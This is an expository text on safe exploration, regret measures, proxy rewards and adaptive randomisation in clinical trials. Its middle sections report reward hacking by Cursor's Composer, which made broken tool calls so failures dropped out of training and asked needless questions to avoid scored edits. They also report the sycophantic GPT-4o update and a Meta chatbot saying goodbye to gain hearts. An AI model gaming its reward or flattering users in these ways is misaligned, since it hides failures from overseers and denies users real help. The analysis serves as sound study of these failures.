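where K is the number of new options and L grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of people. Apart from L, no algorithm can avoid this extra cost in the worst case. Halving the tolerated loss from 10% to 5% doubles it, because each person on usual care then adds half as much to the budget. The cost is small if usual care is nearly as good as the best option, since the people who get it lose little.

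Requiring the total reward to clear the floor only at the end adds as much regret in the worst case as requiring it throughout. In simulations, however, a rule with only the final requirement had much lower regret than Conservative UCB, because it could explore early, falling below the floor as it did. An operator who accepts a final guarantee instead of a continuous one lets early users bear more of the loss.

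All this requires some knowledge of usual care. Wu and colleagues show that a system can estimate μ₀ as it learns without changing the order of the regret. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, points out that setting separate limits for usual care and for a new option can count the same estimation error twice. Cheng's method sets limits directly on the difference between the two, so the system falls back on usual care less often.

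A percentage floor still allows losses to accumulate. At α = 10%, a system could give everyone B for ever, because B's 50% success rate is above the floor of 49.5%. Hu and colleagues aim for a stricter guarantee, in which the total expected loss relative to usual care grows only logarithmically with the number of people. Their algorithm starts by following usual care half the time and a learning rule the other half. It doubles the learning rule's share when the estimates show a large enough advantage over usual care, and restarts more cautiously when the learning rule does worse than allowed. Its regret against the best fixed option still grows roughly with the square root of the number of people, even if success rates change arbitrarily.

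The guarantee holds only if usual care includes every option with some known probability. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) cites a proof that a system can't have both constant regret against usual care and sublinear regret against all the other options if usual care is a single option and the system sees only the results of what it tries. With a fixed limit on losses, the system can't keep testing options that may be worse. But if doctors already give both A and B, following usual care produces evidence on each. However, the theorem assumes random choices with known probabilities, while real doctors choose according to the patient.

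### The trial norm of competent care

Trial ethics also sets a minimum, but it applies to each participant. Hey (2019), in *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics*, argues from clinical equipoise that no patient should get less than competent care and that taking part should not systematically disadvantage anyone. A constraint on the running total guarantees neither. After 9,000 people have had usual care, a 10% allowance would let the next 1,000 people all get an option that never works. A sensible learning rule would stop using that option much sooner, but the constraint would not require it to.

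A stage-wise constraint comes closer to the trial norm. It requires the expected result at every step to stay near that of usual care, so good results for earlier people cannot offset risks to later ones. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) notes that this allows "no free exploration". The system must either know enough about an option to show that it is safe before first using it, or choose it with so small a probability that the expected result barely changes. The second method keeps each person's expected result near that of usual care, but someone may still get a terrible option.

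To decide whether an option is competent care, experts judge the option itself, before anyone knows the true success rates. *Rejoinder*, a contribution to a debate about adaptive trials, argues that if a reasonable minority of experts may ethically give a treatment to all their patients, a trial may assign it with some probability. B could pass this test even if usual care had a 55% success rate. An option that all experts reject would fail, no matter how rarely the system used it.

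A designer can use both kinds of protection by having experts decide which options the system may try and adding a conservative constraint to limit the losses if the experts are wrong. Where no expert community or established practice exists, a human mentor's choices might serve as the baseline.

### When the best option changes

So far each option has had a fixed success rate. Suppose instead that A succeeds for 60% of the first 500 people and B for 50%, and that the rates then swap. Either option alone gives 550 expected successes, so a system that always picks A has zero regret against the best single option. A comparator that switched at the right moment would have 600. Dynamic regret uses this more demanding comparator, which has the best option at each moment:

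dynamic regret = Σ (μ*(t) − E[μ(t)]), summed over the people t = 1, 2, …, n

where μ*(t) is the success rate of whichever option is best for person t. *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* (2022) treats the two comparators as the ends of a scale, set by how often the comparator may switch. In the example, a single switch makes up the full 50 successes.

How well a system can do depends on how much the success rates change. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) measures this by adding up the largest change in any option's rate at each step. The limit on this total is called the variation budget, V. The paper proves that with K options and n people served, the worst-case dynamic regret is at least of the order of (K × V)^(1/3) × n^(2/3), and it gives a method that nearly achieves this.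 With a fixed V, serving 1,000 times as many people reduces the average loss per person only tenfold, compared with about 32-fold if success rates never change. If V grows in proportion to n, so does the regret, and the average loss does not tend to zero.

It is hard to decide how much past data to use. Older results reduce the effect of chance but may reflect success rates that no longer apply. Telling A from B with about 92% confidence requires trying each on 100 people, so if the better option can change every 200 people, it may change just as the system identifies it.

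A system also has to keep checking options it has rejected. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the loss from checking remains even if outcomes contain no noise, because an option may improve while nobody is using it. Suppose one try were enough to measure B exactly. Trying it on one person in 100 would lose one success per 1,000 people while A is better. If B then improved to 80%, an average of 50 people would miss the improvement before the next check, losing 10 successes. With one check per 1,000 people, the loss while A is better falls to 0.1 successes per 1,000 people, but the average loss after the improvement rises to 100 successes. The logarithmic guarantees described earlier come from rules that return to an inferior option at ever longer intervals, so the longer such a rule has been running, the longer it is likely to take to detect an improvement.

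### When the system changes the people it serves

Dynamic regret still assumes that success rates change for reasons unrelated to the system. Suppose that A and B are antibiotics and that heavy use of A breeds resistance to both. If everyone gets B, it cures 50% of patients. If everyone gets A, resistance soon reduces its cure rate to 40% and B's to 30%. A is always 10 points better for the next patient, so a system that always gives A has zero regret, static or dynamic. Yet it cures about 100 fewer patients per 1,000 than a system that always gives B.

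Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, show why ordinary regret misses this. It compares the system with an alternative that secretly makes different choices while the world keeps responding to the choices the system really made. A system could even achieve low regret by making every alternative look bad, for instance by repeating an action that ruins all later results equally. Their replacement, policy regret, compares the system's losses with those it would have had if it had followed the alternative from the beginning and the world had responded to that. (Kasy and Sautmann use the same name for simple regret, which is a different quantity.)

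No learning rule can guarantee sublinear policy regret in every environment. Arora and colleagues prove this with an environment where the first action determines all later losses. A system that starts with the wrong action can never recover, although its ordinary regret is zero.

If the effects of an action last for at most m steps, the problem becomes manageable. The system keeps the same option for a block of τ steps, with τ larger than m, and passes only the average result to an ordinary learning rule. If R(J) is that rule's regret limit over J rounds, the policy regret over n steps is at most

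τ × R(n/τ) + n × m/τ + τ

Longer blocks reduce the share of rounds affected by the previous option, but they leave fewer blocks to learn from. If an ordinary rule's regret grows like the square root of n, the best block length gives policy regret of order n^(2/3). The operator can run the method without knowing m, but needs a rough idea of it to judge the guarantee. If resistance takes years to develop, the blocks would also have to last years.

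Lasting effects also complicate the safety budget. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that returning to the baseline policy may not build up the budget immediately, because the result depends on the situation earlier actions created. In that setting, a system cannot keep its total reward at or above the baseline's actual total at every moment.

### The case for never ceasing to learn

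If the world keeps changing, a system that stops learning will eventually fall behind. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that many deployed systems should therefore never stop learning. They limit the claim to "measurable deployment", in which the system cannot find or represent a perfect policy but still receives a usable signal of how well it is doing. This excludes a program that has completely solved checkers, because it has nothing left to learn. For other systems, they list four sources of change: the system's own actions, outside events, new goals set by the operator, and situations that never came up in training.

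One of their examples is Cursor Tab, a code-completion system from the company behind Composer. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and each cycle of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. With online learning, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Another example is Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders, which kept learning in use. Lyft attributed faster pick-ups and over $30 million a year in extra revenue to the system. Because each match moves a driver and so changes the next match, Lyft tested the system by alternating between policies. The blocks that Arora and colleagues use are similar and have the same purpose.

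These results show that continual learning can work commercially. They are weaker evidence that it beats frequent retraining with a human check before each release. Behdin and colleagues accept that such retraining can also count as continual adaptation, but they object that people then decide when and how the system changes, which limits it to what people know. In a medical setting, the approver may want people to make those decisions.

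Behdin and colleagues also consider the argument that fixed systems are safer because people can test them thoroughly before release. They reply that a fixed system either gets worse as the world changes or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. Freezing a system is therefore not automatically safe, but it doesn't follow that unsupervised updates are safer. They advise operators to monitor the system continually and keep a fallback policy ready. The fallback is also a natural comparator, since the operator could switch to it at any time.

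Even in a world that never changes, a system with limited memory may have to keep learning. Kumar and colleagues explain that such a system must discard some information to make room for more, so its average regret usually persists and its learning is never "done". *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* defines the field as the study of problems where "the best agents never stop learning". According to *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), exploration doesn't end either, so some people will always be worse off because of it.

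### Hindsight rationality

If there is no final, optimal policy to reach, distance from it is a poor measure of success. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose judging a system by how well it acts in the situations it actually reaches. They consider "deviations", which are systematic changes to its behaviour, such as following one fixed policy throughout. The loss from not making such a change is the deviation regret:

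ρ(φ) = (1/n) × Σ (E[G(t) with φ] − E[G(t) without φ]), summed over t = 1, 2, …, n

G(t) is the reward over a fixed number of future steps, usually with later rewards counting for less, and φ is the deviation. Both expectations start from the situation the system actually reached at step t. A system is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if this average tends to zero for every deviation in the set.

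In the longer version of the paper, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) use a two-state example to show how deviation regret differs from policy regret. Staying earns 2 per step in the good state and 1 in the bad one, while moving between them gives a reward of −10. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. A system that has landed in the bad state can earn a discounted total of 2 by staying or −8 by moving back, so it should stay. Policy regret would keep comparing it with a system that had never left the good state. Staying adds nothing to deviation regret, because it is the best choice still available. If each step's reward counted more than about 92% as much as the previous step's, moving back would be better and staying would add to deviation regret.

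Researchers disagree about whether this standard is sensible. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) says that this kind of regret has no natural interpretation when the environment responds to the system. Elelimy and colleagues answer that it shows how much better the system could have done in the situations it actually faced. Their answer holds for someone deciding what the system should do next. But deviation regret doesn't count damage that nobody can undo. If antibiotic resistance is permanent, a system that caused it and now gives everyone A has no deviation regret. Someone deciding whether to release such a system needs the comparison from the beginning, even if only a simulation can provide it.

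Elelimy and colleagues accept that deviation regret cannot rank two systems, because each system's actions affect the situations it faces. Deviation regret can still detect a system that has stopped adapting. They trained a standard learning algorithm on a simulated swimming robot that never returned to its starting position, and all ten runs had failed by about 20 million steps. They then tested saved earlier versions of each system from the situations that system had reached, and the best of these versions nearly always did better than the failing system. An operator could make the same check by saving old versions to compare with the current one.

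Estimating deviation regret from ordinary records is harder. The proof that the estimate works requires the system to take every action with at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 10% and a horizon of five steps, the result of a single run can be multiplied by up to 100,000, so estimates may be very unreliable. A medical system also could not keep a 10% chance of giving a treatment known to be harmful.

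People often describe early losses as the harm a system does "before it converges". If the system never converges, "early" has to mean soon after a change. Suppose that which of A and B is better may change every 1,000 people, and that the operator knows when to test them again. Repeating the earlier test of 100 people per option each time loses 16 successes per 1,000 people for as long as the system runs, and most of that loss falls on the 200 people in each test. A fifth of all users are therefore early users, however long the system has been running. Total regret grows without limit and is not very informative about such a system, so an approver should ask for the loss per 1,000 people and how long it stays high after a change. If the comparator is usual care, somebody also has to keep measuring its success rate, because that can change too.

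## Checking that the reward stands for people's welfare

Every calculation so far has assumed that the system can observe whether an option helped. Deployed systems usually observe something else, such as a click, a thumbs-up or an edit that the user keeps. Such a signal is called a proxy reward when the system optimises it in place of the benefit people care about. Regret then measures the shortfall in the proxy reward, and a regret guarantee limits only that shortfall.

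Suppose again that option A helps 60% of people and option B helps 50%, but that B also flatters them, so 60% approve of B and only 50% approve of A. Vogel's threshold rule, with a required lead of 10, loses 11 successes per 1,000 people when it uses data on the benefit itself. When it uses approval instead, it settles on B in all but about one run in 60 and loses 89. An equal split loses only 50 because it ignores the data, while a system that learns better from approval gives more people the worse option.

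How accurate does the signal have to be? If each option's average signal is within ε of its average benefit, then after n people

regret in benefit ≤ regret in the signal + 2εn

The factor of 2 appears because the signal can understate the best option by ε and overstate a worse one by ε. A good learning rule keeps the first term small, but the second grows in proportion to the number of people. Errors of just over 5 percentage points in opposite directions are enough to reverse the order of A and B. An equal error in both options does not affect the choice, so a reviewer should ask which kinds of behaviour the signal overrates relative to others.

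### How Cursor trains Composer

Cursor's coding model Composer learns from proxy rewards. Jackson and colleagues described the process in March 2026. Cursor records how people respond to the model's work and turns billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these sessions into reward signals. It uses these signals to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and then runs the updated model through test suites. If the results aren't significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version and repeats the process. The cycle takes only five hours so that the rewards come from the same model that the company is updating, or very nearly. Training on older data is harder and more likely to push a habit past the point where it still raises the reward.

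Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. The model's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no baseline rates or margins of error. Users feel a shorter wait directly, but the other two measures are close to the reward, since Cursor trains on users' responses and on edits. An edit can persist because the code is good or because nobody has noticed a bug in it, and dissatisfied messages can fall because users have given up.

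### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor's model Composer works by calling tools that read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward for those tasks.

In an invented example, 70 of every 100 requests are easy and 30 are hard. Composer completes 90% of the easy tasks it tries and 30% of the hard ones. A success scores +1 and a failure −1. If Composer tries everything, it completes 72 tasks and scores 44. If it makes a broken call on every hard task and leaves it undone, it completes 63 tasks but scores 56, because the 21 failures and nine successes on hard tasks are no longer in the data. Measured regret relative to the higher-scoring policy falls from 12 to zero, even though users get nine fewer completed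 tasks.

Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Clinical trials have a similar safeguard, since the main analysis normally includes every patient assigned to a treatment, even those who stop taking it. In long tasks, the penalty for a broken call may be too weak to matter. When Cursor trained a later version, Composer 2.5, one error among hundreds of tool calls hardly changed the final reward. Cursor therefore inserted a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools. For that step only, it trained the model towards the choices that a teacher model made with the hint.

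The other fault led Composer to ask clarifying questions in place of making risky edits. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so code it didn't write could not lower its score. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never discouraged further questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

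For example, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward for Tab, Cursor's code-completion system: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and zero for showing nothing. A suggestion with probability p of acceptance has an expected reward of p − 0.25, so the system scores best by showing nothing when p is below 25%. Cursor intends this, because unwanted suggestions distract people while they type.

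Someone who has asked Composer for a change, however, gets nothing useful from endless questions. Under Tab's reward, an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance would score −0.05 on average, and a question would score zero. If the answers didn't help, a system that kept asking would have no measured regret, even though the user would never get the 20% chance of a good edit. Subtracting 0.1 for each question would solve this. A question that raised the chance of acceptance to 60% would still be worthwhile, with a net score of 0.25, but a useless one would score −0.1, which is worse than attempting the edit. Cursor has not published its own correction in this detail.

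Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate rose by 28%. We can check whether this improvement came from avoiding difficult cases by comparing the number of accepted suggestions before and after. The new number was 0.79 × 1.28, or about 1.01 times the old one, so users got about as many useful suggestions as before and fewer unwanted ones. If Tab had made half as many suggestions, the same rise in the acceptance rate would have meant 36% fewer accepted suggestions.

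### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task better. The model can exploit a weakness at any step from data collection to the reward calculation. But they argue that live training also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark exposes it. Real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack effectively gives developers a bug report.

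The argument is that "if our reward truly captures what users want", raising it leads by definition to a better model. That is true, but a reviewer needs to find out whether the reward does capture what users want. It did not in either of Cursor's two cases. Users' reactions could not correct the first fault while Cursor was discarding the relevant examples. Cursor found the second fault through monitoring, after the reward had encouraged it.

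Coding is also a favourable case because users can often run the code straight away, and Cursor gets their feedback within an hour of an edit. But a security hole may not show up for months. For longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

*OneRec-V2*, a video recommendation system, provides a weaker test of the same idea. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues that using direct user feedback reduces reward hacking, compared with using a separate model that predicts users' reactions. In one setting, training on direct feedback raised time spent in the app by 0.299% and watch time by 0.610%, while training with the predictive model raised them by 0.269% and 0.537%. But the feedback signals are based partly on viewing time, so we can't tell from these gains whether viewers are better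 off.

### When users like the fault

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that many users found absurdly flattering. The update came from periodic retraining on user feedback rather than continuous learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, each with new training and a review before release.

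OpenAI's April update made several changes, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check. The updated model's replies validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

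OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

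*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds that people given the worse model in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily, so approval and repeated use both favoured it. Cursor's argument gets some support from the fact that vocal users complained as soon as everybody had the update. However, the version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted, and it remained the default. User complaints exposed the extreme case within days but did not remove the milder one. If OpenAI had been releasing a version every five hours, it could have shipped more than 20 further versions before the rollback was complete, each trained on reactions to the one before.

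*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's ratings match their interests. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one rated its answers about 9% higher in quality than the others did and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

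These are intentions reported straight after the conversation, and some participants may have been in the right. A second experiment, with 804 people, addressed the second problem by using invented conflicts in which most human judges had blamed the user. The sycophantic answers had larger effects in this experiment, about 2 points on participants' belief that they were in the right and 1.5 on their willingness to make amends, and again received higher ratings.

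Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot partly to attract "Love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to a message (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). They compared three versions that gave this aim different weights, using at least a million prompts for each. The version with the highest weight got 28% more hearts than the version with none, but its helpfulness score, given by a model trained on expert judgments, was 16% lower. The version with a third of that weight got 9.7% more hearts and scored 4% lower on helpfulness. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so the 28% gain amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

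People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to get one. As a result, the share of responses with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Han and colleagues had checked beforehand that hearts were linked to longer-term use. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. But satisfied people may give more hearts and stay longer. The correlation doesn't show that changing the chatbot to get more hearts will make anyone stay, or that staying is good for them.

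### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have long used proxies called surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcomes patients care about, usually because researchers can get them sooner. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested one whose value many doctors had taken for granted, the suppression of frequent premature heartbeats in heart attack survivors. Survivors with these heartbeats are at higher risk of sudden death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress such beats, so it seemed reasonable that the drugs would save lives. Both were already on the market, and *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that manufacturers estimated over 200,000 Americans were taking them in April 1989.

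CAST recruited people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature heartbeats an hour. The investigators first tried the drugs, including a third, moricizine, on each patient. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people, and a drug had suppressed the premature beats in 1,727 of them. They randomly assigned only these patients to continue with the drug or take a placebo.

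The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months, during which 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The death rate was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The treatment was meant to prevent deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, but there were 33 of these with the drugs and nine with placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

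Everyone in the drug group had already responded well by the surrogate measure. An online-learning system with premature beats as its reward would have learned to prefer the drugs to a placebo, and its measured regret would have been low. At the trial's final death rates, about 48 more of every 1,000 patients would have died within ten months than with a placebo. A system that learned only from premature beats might also have rejected beta blockers, another class of heart drug. Maloney notes that beta blockers improved survival after a heart attack for reasons apparently unrelated to those beats.

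Ordinary patient records could easily have hidden the harm. In CAST and its successor, patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress had about a third fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than those whose beats were hard to suppress, even after adjustment for other differences. Easy suppression was a sign of lower risk, but doctors who compared the two groups might have concluded that suppression was protecting people. Only the comparison with placebo showed what the drugs did. The heart reactions at Meta pose the same problem, since a signal can predict a good outcome without being safe to maximise.

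Moricizine did not show a significant increase in deaths at first, and the investigators studied it further in CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an account of both studies, explains that they stopped that trial early too, because of excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks and little chance of a long-term survival benefit. Doctors later applied CAST's findings to many kinds of heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that this went beyond the evidence, since the trial had studied only heart attack survivors. Similarly, evidence for or against a proxy may not carry over to new users. This matters for Cursor, which is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations and types of work.

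### What a reviewer can demand

A system that updates every five hours cannot wait ten months for each reward, so it has to learn from a proxy. A reviewer can still insist that the operator judge the results by a better measure of people's welfare.

The operator should have at least one outcome measure that is not part of the reward. For Composer, this could be the share of requests that end in working code, with requests that end in a broken tool call or a question counted in the total. Cursor's test suite, CursorBench, partly meets this need. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it uses tasks from the company's engineers and assesses code quality and the model's behaviour towards the user. But Cursor's engineers may not be typical customers. The report also describes how the team adds new rewards when bad habits appear during training, such as leaving long passages of reasoning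 in code comments. Once a measure becomes a reward, it can no longer serve as an independent check, and the reviewer should ask for another.

A poor result on the outside measure must also be grounds for blocking a release. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on expert testers' concerns, even when A/B tests look good. When releases are frequent, the operator should compare each version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor. Most tests would miss a decline of 0.1 percentage points per release, but at one release every five hours, such declines could add up to more than 3 points in a week.

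Some harms appear only with time, so the reviewer should ask for delayed follow-up. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the GPT-4o update, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". An operator could check after a month whether an edit has caused bugs, or whether someone who asked for advice about a quarrel now thinks the advice was good. The follow-up has to include people who have stopped using the system, because it may have served them worst. Frequent updates make the results hard to interpret, since a user could use 144 versions of Composer in 30 days. To learn what one version does, the operator has to keep a randomly chosen group on it for the whole period and compare them with a similar group on another version.

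Finally, the operator should set aside a random group of users who get the same versions as everyone else but whose data never enter training. If the system improves for the people it learns from but not for this group, it has adapted to quirks of the training data. People who opt out of training are no substitute, because they may differ from other users. The group has to be large, because detecting a fall in the true success rate from 60% to 58%, with 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, takes about 9,500 people on each of the two versions compared. The group is also useful only if the operator judges its results by the outside measure rather than by approval, since people who had no part in the training may like a flattering model just as much.

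## Assigning people while the system learns

Once an operator has an outcome worth learning from, it must choose between equal and response-adaptive randomisation for people who arrive while the results come in. Website operators have widely adopted adaptive methods, but trial statisticians still argue about them. Robertson and colleagues quote one critic's advice to "Just Say No" when offered such a design.

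### Thompson sampling step by step

Thompson sampling, the best-known adaptive method, randomly draws a plausible success rate for each option and gives the next person the option with the higher draw. For yes-or-no outcomes, each draw comes from a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), where a and b are like counts of earlier successes and failures, according to course slides from the University of Washington. The distribution has an average of a/(a + b) and narrows as the counts grow. Both options start at Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally likely. Each success then adds 1 to that option's a, and each failure adds 1 to its b.

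Given the results so far, the probability that option A gets the higher draw equals the probability that A is the better option. The next person therefore gets A with that probability.

Suppose again that A's true success rate is 60% and B's is 50%, but that A fails for the first person, B succeeds for the second, and B fails for the third.

| Results so far | Distribution for A | Distribution for B | Chance that the next person gets A | Tempered chance |
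|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 50% |
| One failure on A | Beta(1, 2) | Beta(1, 1) | 33% | 41% |
| Then one success on B | Beta(1, 2) | Beta(2, 1) | 17% | 31% |
| Then one failure on B | Beta(1, 2) | Beta(2, 2) | 30% | 40% |

A rule that always used the option with the better record would never return to A after the second result. Thompson sampling still gives A to one in six of the next people, so it can recover from the bad start, but it gives the other five the worse option on the evidence of two people.

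Trial versions reduce this overreaction by tempering the probabilities. Robertson and colleagues give the formula, which comes from the statisticians Peter Thall and Kyle Wathen:

chance of A = P^c ÷ (P^c + (1 − P)^c)

Here P is the probability that A is better. Setting c to 0 gives equal randomisation, and setting it to 1 gives Thompson sampling. Thall and Wathen suggested either c = 1/2, as in the table's last column, or c = i/(2n) for the i-th of n people. With the second choice, the third person in a trial of 200 would have a 49.7% chance of getting A, instead of 17% under Thompson sampling. By the end of the trial c reaches 1/2, and a person would have only an 81% chance of getting A when the probability that A is better is 95%.

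Robertson and colleagues simulated these rules for two treatments with success rates of 25% and 35%. With 654 people, equal randomisation produced 196 successes on average, against 229 if everyone had received the better treatment. Thompson sampling produced 220, and the two tempered versions 215 and 210. Thompson sampling cut the regret from 33 to 9, although in about 4% of runs it gave far more people the worse treatment.

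### Korn and Freidlin's objection

Those figures are for a fixed number of participants. Korn and Freidlin (2011), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization: Is it useful?*, instead required each design to reach the same power. They simulated tempered Thompson sampling in trials of a new treatment against a control. With response rates of 20% and 40%, equal randomisation left an average of 92.4 people without a response, and the adaptive designs left 93.5 or 92.9 (quoted in Yuan and Yin, 2011, *On the Usefulness of Outcome-Adaptive Randomization*).

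Under an equal split 30% of people respond, so a trial with 92.4 failures has 132 participants. If an adaptive trial gave two-thirds of its participants the better treatment, 93.5 failures would mean about 140 participants and a response rate of about 33%. Each participant would be more likely to respond, but more people would fail to respond because the trial would be larger. Korn and Freidlin found no benefit from adaptation and recommended equal randomisation, or a fixed 2:1 ratio if a better chance of getting the new treatment would attract many more patients.

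The trial has to grow because a comparison needs enough people on both sides. The variance of the difference between the two observed success rates is

pA(1 − pA)/nA + pB(1 − pB)/nB

where pA and pB are the true rates and nA and nB are the numbers of people on each option. Taking people away from B increases the second term faster than adding them to A reduces the first. The table shows how large a trial of A and B has to be, at three fixed ratios, to match the precision of an equal split of 1,000 people.

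| Ratio of A to B | Participants | People on B | Failures | Regret (lost successes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| 2:1 | 1,133 | 378 | 491 | 38 |
| 4:1 | 1,582 | 316 | 664 | 32 |

The last two columns rank the designs in opposite orders. The 2:1 trial has more failures than the equal one because it includes 133 more people, who would have been ill anyway. If they had stayed outside the smaller trial and all received A, treatment would still have failed for about 53 of them. Over the same 1,133 people, the equal split leads to about 503 failures and the 2:1 trial to 491. Regret compares participants' losses more fairly here because it leaves out failures that no choice between A and B could have prevented.

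Korn and Freidlin's conclusion can still be right because of people outside the trial. Suppose that for every participant, ten patients elsewhere get B and will switch to A when the trial ends. Recruiting 133 more participants then keeps 1,330 outside patients on B for longer, which loses 133 successes to save 12. The case for equal randomisation is strongest when many people are waiting for the trial's result. Extra participants may also have to undergo biopsies or additional hospital visits, a burden that neither column includes.

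### How much a two-arm trial can save

Yuan and Yin calculated the most that any adaptive design could reduce failures while keeping the same power, in a trial of fixed size with a standard test. The best ratio of people on A to people on B is √pA to √pB, where pA and pB are the response rates. If those rates are 60% and 50%, about 52% of people get A, which saves roughly one failure per 450 people. The maximum saving is typically below 1% when the new treatment's response rate is up to 50% higher than the control's, and often below 3% when it is twice as high.

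Giovagnoli (2021), in *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials*, describes a modern approach that starts from such a target. The designer chooses what share of people should get each treatment, as a compromise between participants' interests and the needs of the analysis, and then uses a rule that moves the allocation towards that share as estimates of the success rates improve. Zhu, Rosenberger and Hu tested one of these rules in a reply to Korn and Freidlin. The reply missed the journal's deadline for letters and eventually appeared in Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), *A historical note*.

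For success rates of 20% and 35% and a power of 80%, an equal split needed 219 participants and had 159 failures. The targeted rule needed 210 and had 150. Tempered Thompson sampling needed 218 and had 152, while a fixed 2:1 ratio needed 240 and had 168. The targeted rule had nine fewer failures than the equal split, but under Yuan and Yin's formula the reduction should be at most about three. Some disagreement is expected because the formula is a large-sample approximation. But Zhu and colleagues give no type I error rates, and a test that finds differences too readily would also make a design seem to need fewer people.

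Sofía Villar, who added a commentary to the reply, lists other assumptions behind Korn and Freidlin's result. Their trials could not stop early, and the new treatment was never worse than the control. The second assumption favours the fixed 2:1 ratio. If the control is better, a 2:1 trial gives two-thirds of its participants the worse treatment until it ends, whereas an adaptive trial can start assigning more people to the control.

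The statistician Donald Berry, a prominent advocate of adaptive trials, replied to Korn and Freidlin in an editorial in the same journal. According to Zhu and colleagues, Berry pointed to the limits of their simulations and to the great potential of adaptation in trials with several treatments. He also told The ASCO Post, in *Can Bayesian Design Streamline Our Sluggish Clinical Trial System?*, that traditional designs are adaptive too, so the difference is one of degree. His reply leaves much of the objection to two-arm trials unanswered. *Response Adaptive Randomization*, from Berry Consultants, the trial-design firm he co-founded, calls two-arm trials "problematic" for the method because enlarging one group must shrink the other.

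Robertson and colleagues decline to give a general verdict. They point out that the best-known criticisms of adaptation's effect on power tested only Thall and Wathen's version of it, and that other rules can keep the power of an equal split or slightly improve on it. An equal split doesn't always maximise power for yes-or-no outcomes. The share of people on A that does is

√(pA(1 − pA)) ÷ (√(pA(1 − pA)) + √(pB(1 − pB)))

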